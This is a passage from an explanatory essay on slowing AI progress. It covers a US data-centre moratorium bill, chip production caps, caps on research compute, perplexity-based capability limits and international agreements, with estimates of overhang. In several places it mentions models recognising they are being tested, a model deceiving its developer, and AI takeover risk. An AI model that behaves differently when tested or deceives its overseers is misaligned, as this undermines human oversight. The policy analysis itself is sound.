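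The bill would ban anyone in the United States from starting or continuing to build or upgrade an AI data centre from the day it became law. It covers sites with a power capacity above 20 megawatts that either have liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. It also covers sites of any size that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. Judging by the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025, 20 megawatts would power about 18,000 H100s.

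Sites larger than 20 megawatts that are already complete could go on training and running models, so the figure is not a cap on size. The bill does not define upgrading, so it is unclear whether the owners of these sites could replace old chips with new ones. If they could not, America's stock of AI compute would gradually shrink.

The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress passed laws requiring the federal government to review and approve AI products before release, giving workers a share of the economic gains, and preventing job losses due to AI. The laws would also have to require new data centres to create union jobs, do without subsidies, and avoid raising electricity bills or worsening climate change, and nearby communities would have to be able to reject them. One of these laws would have to end the moratorium explicitly. RussellThor complains that the campaign for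 a pause on training has no realistic way to lift the pause, and a moratorium with so many conditions is open to a similar complaint.

The bill's findings do not mention overhang. They quote warnings from AI executives and scientists about lost jobs, surveillance and human extinction, and cite the 2023 open letter asking labs to pause training of models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from Sanders' office, describes the bill as a "reasonable pause" in AI development to ensure human safety. In *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, a press report on his website, Sanders says leading scientists have told him that AI could soon surpass human intelligence and escape human control.

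The bill would nevertheless reduce overhang somewhat. With nowhere to install new chips in the United States, buyers would order fewer, and when the moratorium ended they would have to build data centres before they could expand. But the bill doesn't restrict training, so laboratories could use existing sites for larger runs while they looked for better methods. It would require quarterly reports on each site's energy use, water, noise and wages, but not on its number of chips, which a government would need to know to judge the overhang.

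The bill has little prospect of passing. PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), an Associated Press report, called it unlikely to advance in either chamber, and Fortune (2026) reported that most lawmakers of both parties had rejected the idea. It went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, where PolicySoup's tracking page, *S. 4214 (119th) Congressional Activities*, still listed it in August.

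Critics also question whether stopping construction is the right tool. Turner Lee and West's *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (Brookings, July 2026) discusses the spread of moratoriums and stresses the need to hold companies accountable, which a halt to building does not do by itself. Sanders said in March that the moratorium would "give us the time" to work out how to make AI safe and effective, according to Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026). His bill also makes federal oversight a condition for building again, so it uses the moratorium as pressure to get oversight. If Congress failed to agree on the rules, though, the moratorium would continue without that oversight.

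### When only one place stops building

Several American states and counties have already adopted narrower moratoriums. New York began the first statewide one in July 2026, according to ITPro's *‘A handful of bad actors have done real damage here’*, and in one week in September the governors of New Hampshire, Connecticut and Oregon announced pauses or refusals. Washington Examiner's *America’s AI buildout needs clear rules, not moratoriums* describes New York's order as a one-year pause on certain incomplete applications for state environmental permits for data centres that can draw 50 megawatts or more. Builders who already have permits can continue.

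The Rockefeller Institute, a policy research centre, lists similar proposals in Oklahoma, Minnesota, Vermont and Wisconsin, with a threshold of 100 megawatts. A 100-megawatt site could hold about 90,000 H100s by the same conversion, close to the limit of 10^20 FLOP per second. But most of these measures are motivated by worries about electricity, water and local costs, and a builder can comply by building elsewhere.

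Schrager, in *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums*, says states' control over data centres is largely an illusion, because another state will build what one refuses. IT Brew's *Data center moratoriums are sweeping the nation* quotes the industry analyst Holger Mueller, who expects building to move to other states, Canada or Mexico. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* agrees that projects move, and describes one that met resistance in Memphis and went just across the state line. But it treats this as a reason for a national moratorium, which it argues is the only kind that would give communities time to write rules.

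A national moratorium faces the same problem at a larger scale. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI. If American capacity froze and the rest of the world's kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the world's stock would still reach 5.6 times today's level after three years, compared with 17.6 times without a moratorium. If all the chips that Americans could not install went abroad, the moratorium would not reduce the world's stock.

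The bill's export clause is meant to prevent this. It would forbid the export of chips and computers for AI data centres, or for other large-scale training and use of AI, to any country without comparable laws. It would also cover re-exports and transfers within such countries. If the clause worked, buyers in those countries would lose access to American hardware, and the factories would lose much of their market. Its effect would depend on how far American rules apply to chips made in other countries, and it could not stop China from making its own chips.

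Opponents say the bill would help China. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that it might as well be called the "Hand China the Lead on AI Act", and Senator John Fetterman agreed with a warning that a moratorium amounts to waving a "surrender flag". Based on the shares above, China would catch up in roughly two years if America's compute stood still and China's grew 2.6-fold a year, though it might well take longer because China depends partly on foreign chips. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, which uses chips Huawei designed, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre.

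The bill's findings quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in support of a slowdown, but both made their support conditional on other countries slowing down too. Yet the moratorium would begin in the United States even if no other country followed.

### Who would go short of compute

A limit on hardware affects customers as well as researchers, because data centres serve both. Mueller expects that if demand outgrows the supply of data centres, cloud companies will fail to deliver capacity they have promised, prices will rise, and businesses will have to choose which work to automate. He also worries that some companies could no longer afford enough AI to defend themselves against hackers. A training cap would leave the same chips available for all of these uses.

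A worldwide production cap might affect the leading laboratories last. OpenAI used an estimated 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half between them. They could keep increasing their compute by outbidding other users. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the stock when a production freeze begins and raise their share to 80% over three years. If the stock had by then grown to 2.8 times its original level, their compute would have grown elevenfold, or about 2.2-fold a year, while everyone else's would have shrunk by almost 30%.

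This is an extreme case, since cloud companies have long contracts with other customers and Google and Meta need chips for their own services. But it shows that a production cap could take years to slow the largest training runs, and that other users could bear most of the shortage in the meantime. A limit on how many chips any one company may own or rent would constrain the laboratories sooner. It would not stop the world's stock of chips from growing, so preventing an overhang would also require a production cap.

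The slow start also bears on the efficiency objection, because laboratories that can still grow by outbidding others have less reason to redesign their models than laboratories under a strict training cap. Once the limit binds, it reduces experiments as well as final runs, whereas a training cap leaves all the spare chips available for experiments. The models of Whitfill and colleagues suggest that research would slow as experiments were reduced.

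### Better methods on small clusters

Limits on hardware slow research but do not stop it, and each gain in efficiency lets a developer reach a given capability with fewer chips. Barnett argues that clusters too small for governments to monitor would eventually be enough to train models that could cause a catastrophe. If a single consumer graphics card were enough, controls on compute would probably be unworkable.

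The rates of progress given earlier roughly indicate the time available. Eight H100s running at full speed for a year perform about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, a two-thousandth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If efficiency grows threefold a year, this cluster could match that run after about seven years. At sixfold growth it would take a little over four years, and at 16-fold growth, the median of Scher's estimates for catching up with existing models, under three.

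These times are probably too short for a world with strict limits. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured progress came from methods that help most in large runs, and a laboratory with eight chips would gain less from them. Fewer experiments would also slow the search, and real clusters don't run at full speed. But a radically better architecture could make the times far too long.

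Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because researchers can't unlearn a published method. He rates the loss of control over hardware as difficult to reverse. The two problems compound, since better methods make every untracked chip more useful. A production cap would at least limit the number of such chips.

A production cap could not keep a dangerous model from running once it had been trained, because a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The cap would limit the number of copies, which was the concern in the older sense of overhang. If someone discovered a brain-like architecture that needed no large training run, as RussellThor fears, three years of frozen production would leave about a sixth as much hardware to run it on as three years of growth would.

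## Limits on research compute and on model capability

A cap on chip production leaves laboratories free to decide how much of their compute goes to research. Several proposals from 2026 would restrict that choice or limit how capable a model may be. Their proponents want to slow the efficiency gains that a cap on single training runs would still allow. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that rules which delay only training runs create an efficiency overhang, a stock of unused improvements that could spread to other developers or to China during the delay.

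Under limits on research compute or on model capability, the size of a later jump depends on whether the search for better architectures continues and on how much compute laboratories could quickly switch back to it.

### Audited disclosure of compute use

Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, would begin with disclosure. Under the proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a company would log every job on its chips, with the account responsible, the type of chip, the hours and the model or data involved. It would convert the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable. Capability research would include experiments, the production of training data, final training runs, work that advances both safety and capability, and customer use that later feeds into training. Larsen and Dean admit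 that the category has no crisp definition and many edge cases.

In the fuller version on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that companies publish a report every two weeks and have an outside auditor verify it. Each report would include an estimated error rate and describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had not counted as capability research. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the reports where false statements carry penalties, which could be the safety framework under California's SB 53 at first and financial disclosures later.

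They illustrate the idea with two example reports, one from a company at full speed and one from a company that has moved compute away from capability research:

| Use of compute | Full speed | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customer use that feeds training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Automatic checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
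| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Disclosure does not slow anything by itself, but Lifland argues for it on the grounds that almost every other rule depends on it, since a company could otherwise use unmonitored compute to break the rule. Auditors would have to confirm that the company uses the chips they can see as it reports, and that it has no others.

### How a 15% cap might gain a year

Larsen and Dean propose that companies limit capability research to 15% of their compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They published the proposal quickly and are not very confident in any of its details.

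An estimate like this depends on how much a loss of compute slows research and how much progress remains before the explosion. In the example above, going from 66% to 15% cuts the compute for capability research 4.4-fold. In the analysis described earlier, a tenfold cut makes progress about six times slower, and by the same formula a 4.4-fold cut makes it about 3.2 times slower. If the explosion were five and a half months away at full speed, the cap would stretch that to about seventeen and a half months, a gain of one year.

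The formula assumes that total compute stays constant, but a cap set as a share of compute loosens as a company buys chips. If the company's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, 15% of it in 19 months will equal 66% of it today. Gan's equations, which account for this growth, give a delay of about nine months for the same cut if it lasts throughout his scenario, and about three months if it ends after a year. A gain of a year is therefore plausible, but the true figure could easily be half or twice that.

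Architecture search would continue under the cap. A company with 1.5 million H100s, roughly the number implied by OpenAI's share of the world's compute at the end of 2025, could still use 15% of them, or 225,000. Running at full speed, these could repeat all the experiments behind multi-token prediction, the method in Barnett's catalogue that took the most compute, in half an hour. The cap would limit how many ideas researchers could try and how close to full size they could test them, but it would make few ideas impossible to test. If a radically better architecture takes little compute to test, 15% of the company's chips would be more than enough to find it.

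The cap is less likely to speed up the search overall. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, a 4.4-fold cut in compute roughly halves research speed, and efficiency grows about 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold. Scarcity would have to make researchers about twice as productive with the same experiments to cancel the loss.

### When the cap ends

The chips that now serve customers would still be in the company's data centres, so on the day the cap ended, the company could return to 66% and have 4.4 times as much compute for research as the day before. Contracts with customers might delay the switch by some months. But the company could have spent the revenue from the extra customers on more chips.

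Most of the stored advantage would be hardware. The company would have the same total compute as without the cap, perhaps more, but its methods would be less advanced because research had been slower. It would also have used new methods in training as it found them, within its 15%.

Larsen and Dean think that one extra year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should therefore use it to agree on a more durable regime to replace the cap. If governments failed to agree, the company would return to full-speed research with a year's worth of new chips.

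### Minimum shares and older models

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, sets out several options for American regulation. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies must use all their compute to serve customers. They could still make existing models cheaper to run and might prepare training data for later, but they could not train stronger models.

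A milder rule would require a company to use at least 70% of its compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for capability research. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since most projects contain some of both. The AI Futures Project therefore wants companies to publish the code and results of work done with the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used the safety share for capability research would then pay for all of that research but share the benefit with its competitors. The safety share would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if all of it went to capability research, and rise once the arrangement worked.

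To estimate the effect, the group assumes that safety research helps capability as much as another 5% of compute would, so capability research in effect gets 10%. Architecture search continues with that amount. Publishing the safety work could also spread useful methods to smaller developers and reduce the compute they need to catch up. When the minimums ended, the company could switch back the compute from both shares.

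Another option is to let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. They could still build and sell stronger models in the meantime, so the public would get each one before the company's own researchers did. While progress is slow, a nine-month-old model is nearly as useful as the newest one, and the rule would slow research very little. It would slow research far more if each new model made research much faster than the last. Sceptics of rapid self-improvement might accept the rule because they would expect it to have little effect.

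This lag stores up better research assistance. It doesn't store up compute, because training continues at full scale, and people and older models continue the search for better architectures. As soon as the rule ended, a laboratory could use its newest models for research, and these might be much better at it than the ones they replaced. This kind of jump is hard to predict because the speedup depends on how well AI can do research by then.

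The limits set as constant shares all gain most of their time while capability is low. The AI Futures Project considers this their main weakness because, like Stein-Perlman, it thinks time is more valuable later. It would ideally replace them with a limit on each company's risk, as estimated by outside assessors, and gives about 1% a month as an example. A company with a strong safety case could then advance, and one that caught its model deceiving it would have to stop using that model. But such estimates are subjective, and a government could use them against a company it disliked more easily than it could use a compute share that applies to everyone.

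### Calero's cap, tax and backstop

Felipe Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* combines three limits. Each company would face a hard cap on the compute it may use for research and development in a year, including failed experiments. Below the cap, it would pay a tax that rises with use, starting at a level of use high enough to exempt small companies. A cap on the compute used in any single training run would serve as a backstop.

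Calero proposes no numbers, but suppose for illustration that the yearly cap is 10^27 FLOP, the tax starts at half that amount, and the backstop limits any single run to 10^26 FLOP. A company that spends a tenth of its research compute on final training runs, as one estimate suggests OpenAI does, could do all its planned work under these rules. Without the backstop, it could skip the experiments for a year and put the whole 10^27 FLOP into one run ten times the normal size.

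He wants both a cap and a tax because they suit different harms. If danger increases sharply beyond some level, a cap is better because it sets the quantity directly. If harm rises smoothly, as with the social disruption AI may cause, a tax lets the most valuable research continue and makes the rest too expensive. He suggests a separate tax on the use of highly capable models to address job losses.

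Unlike a fixed cap, a tax also lets companies use more research compute as methods improve, since each FLOP of research becomes worth more and they are willing to pay the tax on it. This makes a later jump smaller but weakens the restriction. For the hard cap, Calero prefers a level that rises slowly and that companies can raise further by getting a safety case approved.

Calero also thinks overhang makes a restriction harder to enforce while it lasts, as in Gan's model of two rivals. More actors can afford to exceed the permitted level, and the reward for doing so grows. He therefore thinks the restrictions should let capability rise slowly, so that the gap between what is permitted and what is possible stays manageable. If progress eventually slows for other reasons, such as physical limits or a lack of new ideas, governments could remove the restrictions without causing a jump in capability.

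Architecture search would continue at a speed set by the cap. The efficiency objection still applies, because a cap or a tax on research compute rewards experiments that need less of it. If researchers adapted as Barnett expects, that would make the restriction less effective. Calero's limits also apply to each company separately, so they would slow the leaders most and let followers narrow the gap, partly by using published research. He accepts that a limit for the whole field might be necessary.

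A company could use the compute that the cap kept out of research to serve customers, then quickly return it to research if the cap were lifted. Calero expects weaker demand for chips to reduce this overhang over several years, though he is not confident.

### Perplexity as a measure of capability

All these limits restrict the inputs to research. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limiting the capability of the resulting models. He wants developers to agree on how far their models may advance, measured partly by perplexity, until they can understand and monitor AI better.

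Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it gives a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a passage has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4, which is their geometric mean. Perplexity is the inverse of this mean, so here it is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1.

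For p₁ to pₙ, the probabilities that the model gave to the n tokens that actually came next,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

In the example it is ln 4, or about 1.39. This is the same quantity as the loss in the scaling laws described earlier.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki reported results for the company's models on its internal code. The last two columns are calculated from his figures, assuming natural logarithms.

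| Level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began to solve open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further major abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

He stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He also expects current alignment checks to become less reliable as the score falls, because models will more often recognise that they are being tested. Developers would stop at an agreed score until they reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning, and then agree on the next limit.

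Pachocki mainly worries that AI could produce a rapid series of fundamental advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, faster than safety research could keep up. Such advances would make compute thresholds outdated, because laboratories could train much stronger models every few months under a cap of 10^26 FLOP. A limit on perplexity would still apply, because a laboratory with a design ten times as efficient would reach the same limit with a tenth of the compute.

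Under a limit on model capability, laboratories would still gain from better architectures. They could build a model of the permitted strength more cheaply and prepare for the next limit, but they could not use the new design to train a stronger base model until the limit rose. They would accumulate both chips and better methods. If the limit held for two years while a laboratory's stock of chips grew 2.5-fold and its efficiency tripled each year, the laboratory could afterwards train with about 56 times the effective compute. Increasing capability in small steps would release this compute gradually only if developers also agreed to wait between steps, since a laboratory with that much in reserve could otherwise take several steps in one training run.

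### What a limit on perplexity would miss

The largest gap is everything that happens after pre-training. Teaching a model to reason step by step greatly improves its capabilities without reducing its perplexity, as OpenAI acknowledges. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Apart from one larger model, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed almost all of that progress. Developers who could no longer improve their base models would also have good reason to put more effort into post-training.

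Perplexity scores are also hard to compare because they depend on the test text, how a model splits text into tokens, and its training data. Microsoft reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft could make this comparison because it has access to OpenAI's test data and splits text the same way. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports Google DeepMind researchers' objection that a low score does not prove accuracy.

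Limits on this loss are also hard to interpret because nobody knows its floor. Suppose loss falls with effective compute at the rate in Gundlach and colleagues' formula, where the distance to the floor is proportional to C^(−0.155). If the floor is 0.4, going from 0.76 to 0.69 takes about four times the effective compute. If the floor is 0.6, it takes about 41 times. The exponent comes from other data, so these are only illustrations, but they show that the same gap between two limits could allow very different amounts of progress, depending on the floor.

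Pachocki gave neither a first limit nor a date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he also did not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Perplexity still helps a company track its own pre-training progress, and unlike training compute, it responds to better methods. A limit based on perplexity would also need tests of finished models, which Pachocki's reference to "other measurements" allows for.

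### Amodei's waiting period and capability thresholds

Eight days after Pachocki, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation in the essay that announced Anthropic's delay. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists risk assessments before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, mandatory tests and audits, and independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. The last two of the five principles would directly limit the speed of development.

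One proposed limit is a waiting period. A model much more capable than its predecessors would be barred from helping to develop the next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the period. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor without human involvement, and to give researchers time to study each new model.

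The rule works like the AI Futures Project's nine-month lag, but with a much shorter delay. If a company finished a much stronger model every six months, a 90-day wait would make its researchers use the previous model about half the time. They could keep searching for better architectures, and the company would still use all its compute, so very little would be stored up for a later jump. The slowdown would also be small unless AI was already doing most of the research.

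The other principle, which Amodei prefers to caps on compute, concerns capability. Regulators could block the training or use of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Diario TI notes that the essay gives no values for them. Tests of finished models would measure gains from post-training, which perplexity misses. But a laboratory often learns what a model can do only after training it, so regulators would have to predict its capabilities or let the training go ahead. Methods and chips would accumulate while a threshold blocked stronger models, as they would under Pachocki's limits.

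In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi treats the five principles as the minimum that legislation should achieve. thezvi also objects that Amodei has to assume careful work and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. Someone who doubts that assumption will find 90 days far too short.

### Enforcement and freedom of research

A limit on research is harder to enforce than one on large training runs. A large run is a single job that occupies many chips for months, whereas research consists of thousands of smaller jobs with different purposes. Calero thinks this difference matters less than it seems, because companies already track their compute carefully and inspectors could use those records. The AI Futures Project proposes placing auditors inside companies and protecting whistleblowers.

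Small auditing errors could matter a lot under a tight cap. Dean and Larsen think that, with additional safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6%, even against a company under strong pressure to evade the rules. If they mean 6% of all compute, a company that reported using 15% might really use 21%. By the formula used above, the slowdown would then be about 2.4-fold instead of 3.2-fold.

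Someone also has to decide what counts as safety research. For its voluntary 14-day wait, Anthropic itself decides which work is safety research and which is capability research, as Tech Trenches complains. Outside auditors would be more neutral, but they would need to understand unpublished research well enough to judge its likely uses, and they would see trade secrets and perhaps customers' data.

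A compute budget is the mildest of these restrictions for researchers, who can still study any subject but can run fewer experiments each year. A rule that treats safety and capability research differently gives auditors influence over what researchers study, and a duty to publish stops them from keeping results private. A ban on certain research goes furthest, and would affect universities and start-ups as well as large companies. Calero expects such a ban to have serious political drawbacks. The ban could also stop useful work, since a method that makes a general model more efficient may also help a model for medicine or weather forecasting.

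### Plan S and Plan A

For the longer term, Larsen and Dean name two possible regimes, Plan S and Plan A. Plan S is an international agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Barnett's regime, from the same institute, also combines limits on compute with restrictions on research.

Such a package restricts research too, because faster efficiency gains make a compute threshold harder to enforce. Suppose governments want to keep capability at the level that 10^25 FLOP gives today. If efficiency grows threefold a year, they will have to lower the threshold to about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP after ten years. Eight H100s at full speed can perform that much computation in six hours, so the threshold would be almost impossible to enforce. If restrictions on research hold growth to 1.3-fold a year, the threshold after ten years is about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. The same eight chips would need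 nearly three years to perform that much, so enforcement might be manageable.

Architecture search would slow down much more under these rules than under a cap on compute alone, although some would probably continue where governments could not see it. Barnett's regime does not limit the number of chips, so if the agreement collapsed, its members would have a large stock of chips but methods not much better than before.

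In Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to hold back the development of more capable AI and build up verification over time. Unusually, the plan also makes all AI research public. The AI Futures Project argues that this makes the agreement easier to verify, broadens the discussion of safety and discourages companies from working on capability. However, any country that left the agreement would have the published methods as well as its own chips.

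The project warns that an international agreement can leave much compute unused for capability research, and that development could be very fast if the agreement dissolved. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives figures for this risk. Under the plan, software progress pauses from about 2030 while compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.

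The table applies this to an explosion that would have taken a year with 2030's compute. It adds slower compute growth, at the 2.5-fold yearly rate of recent chip sales, and Gan's assumption that speed rises with the square root of compute.

| When the agreement breaks down | Compute (2030 = 1) | Duration if tenfold compute means fivefold speed | Duration by the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
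| 2033, with the plan's growth | 100 | 15 days | 5 weeks |
| 2033, with 2.5-fold yearly growth | 16 | 7 to 8 weeks | 3 months |
| 2040, with either | About 10,000 | 14 hours | 4 days |

The figures for 2040 are hard to take literally, because nobody knows whether either rule holds over a 10,000-fold increase and because some steps take time however many chips a laboratory has. The figures for 2033 require much less extrapolation, and even the mildest shortens a year to three months. Forethought accepts that the extra compute could help make AI safer, but fears that the remedy could make the danger much worse.

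Plan A addresses this in two ways. It would modify data centres so that they can only run existing models, which would slow any switch back to training. It also includes what the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction", a mechanism meant to deny both sides the stored compute if the agreement fails. But by then businesses and safety researchers would depend on the same chips, and a government would have to be willing to lose them during a crisis. Limiting how many chips the agreement's members build would reduce that dependence but leave less compute for safety research and customers.
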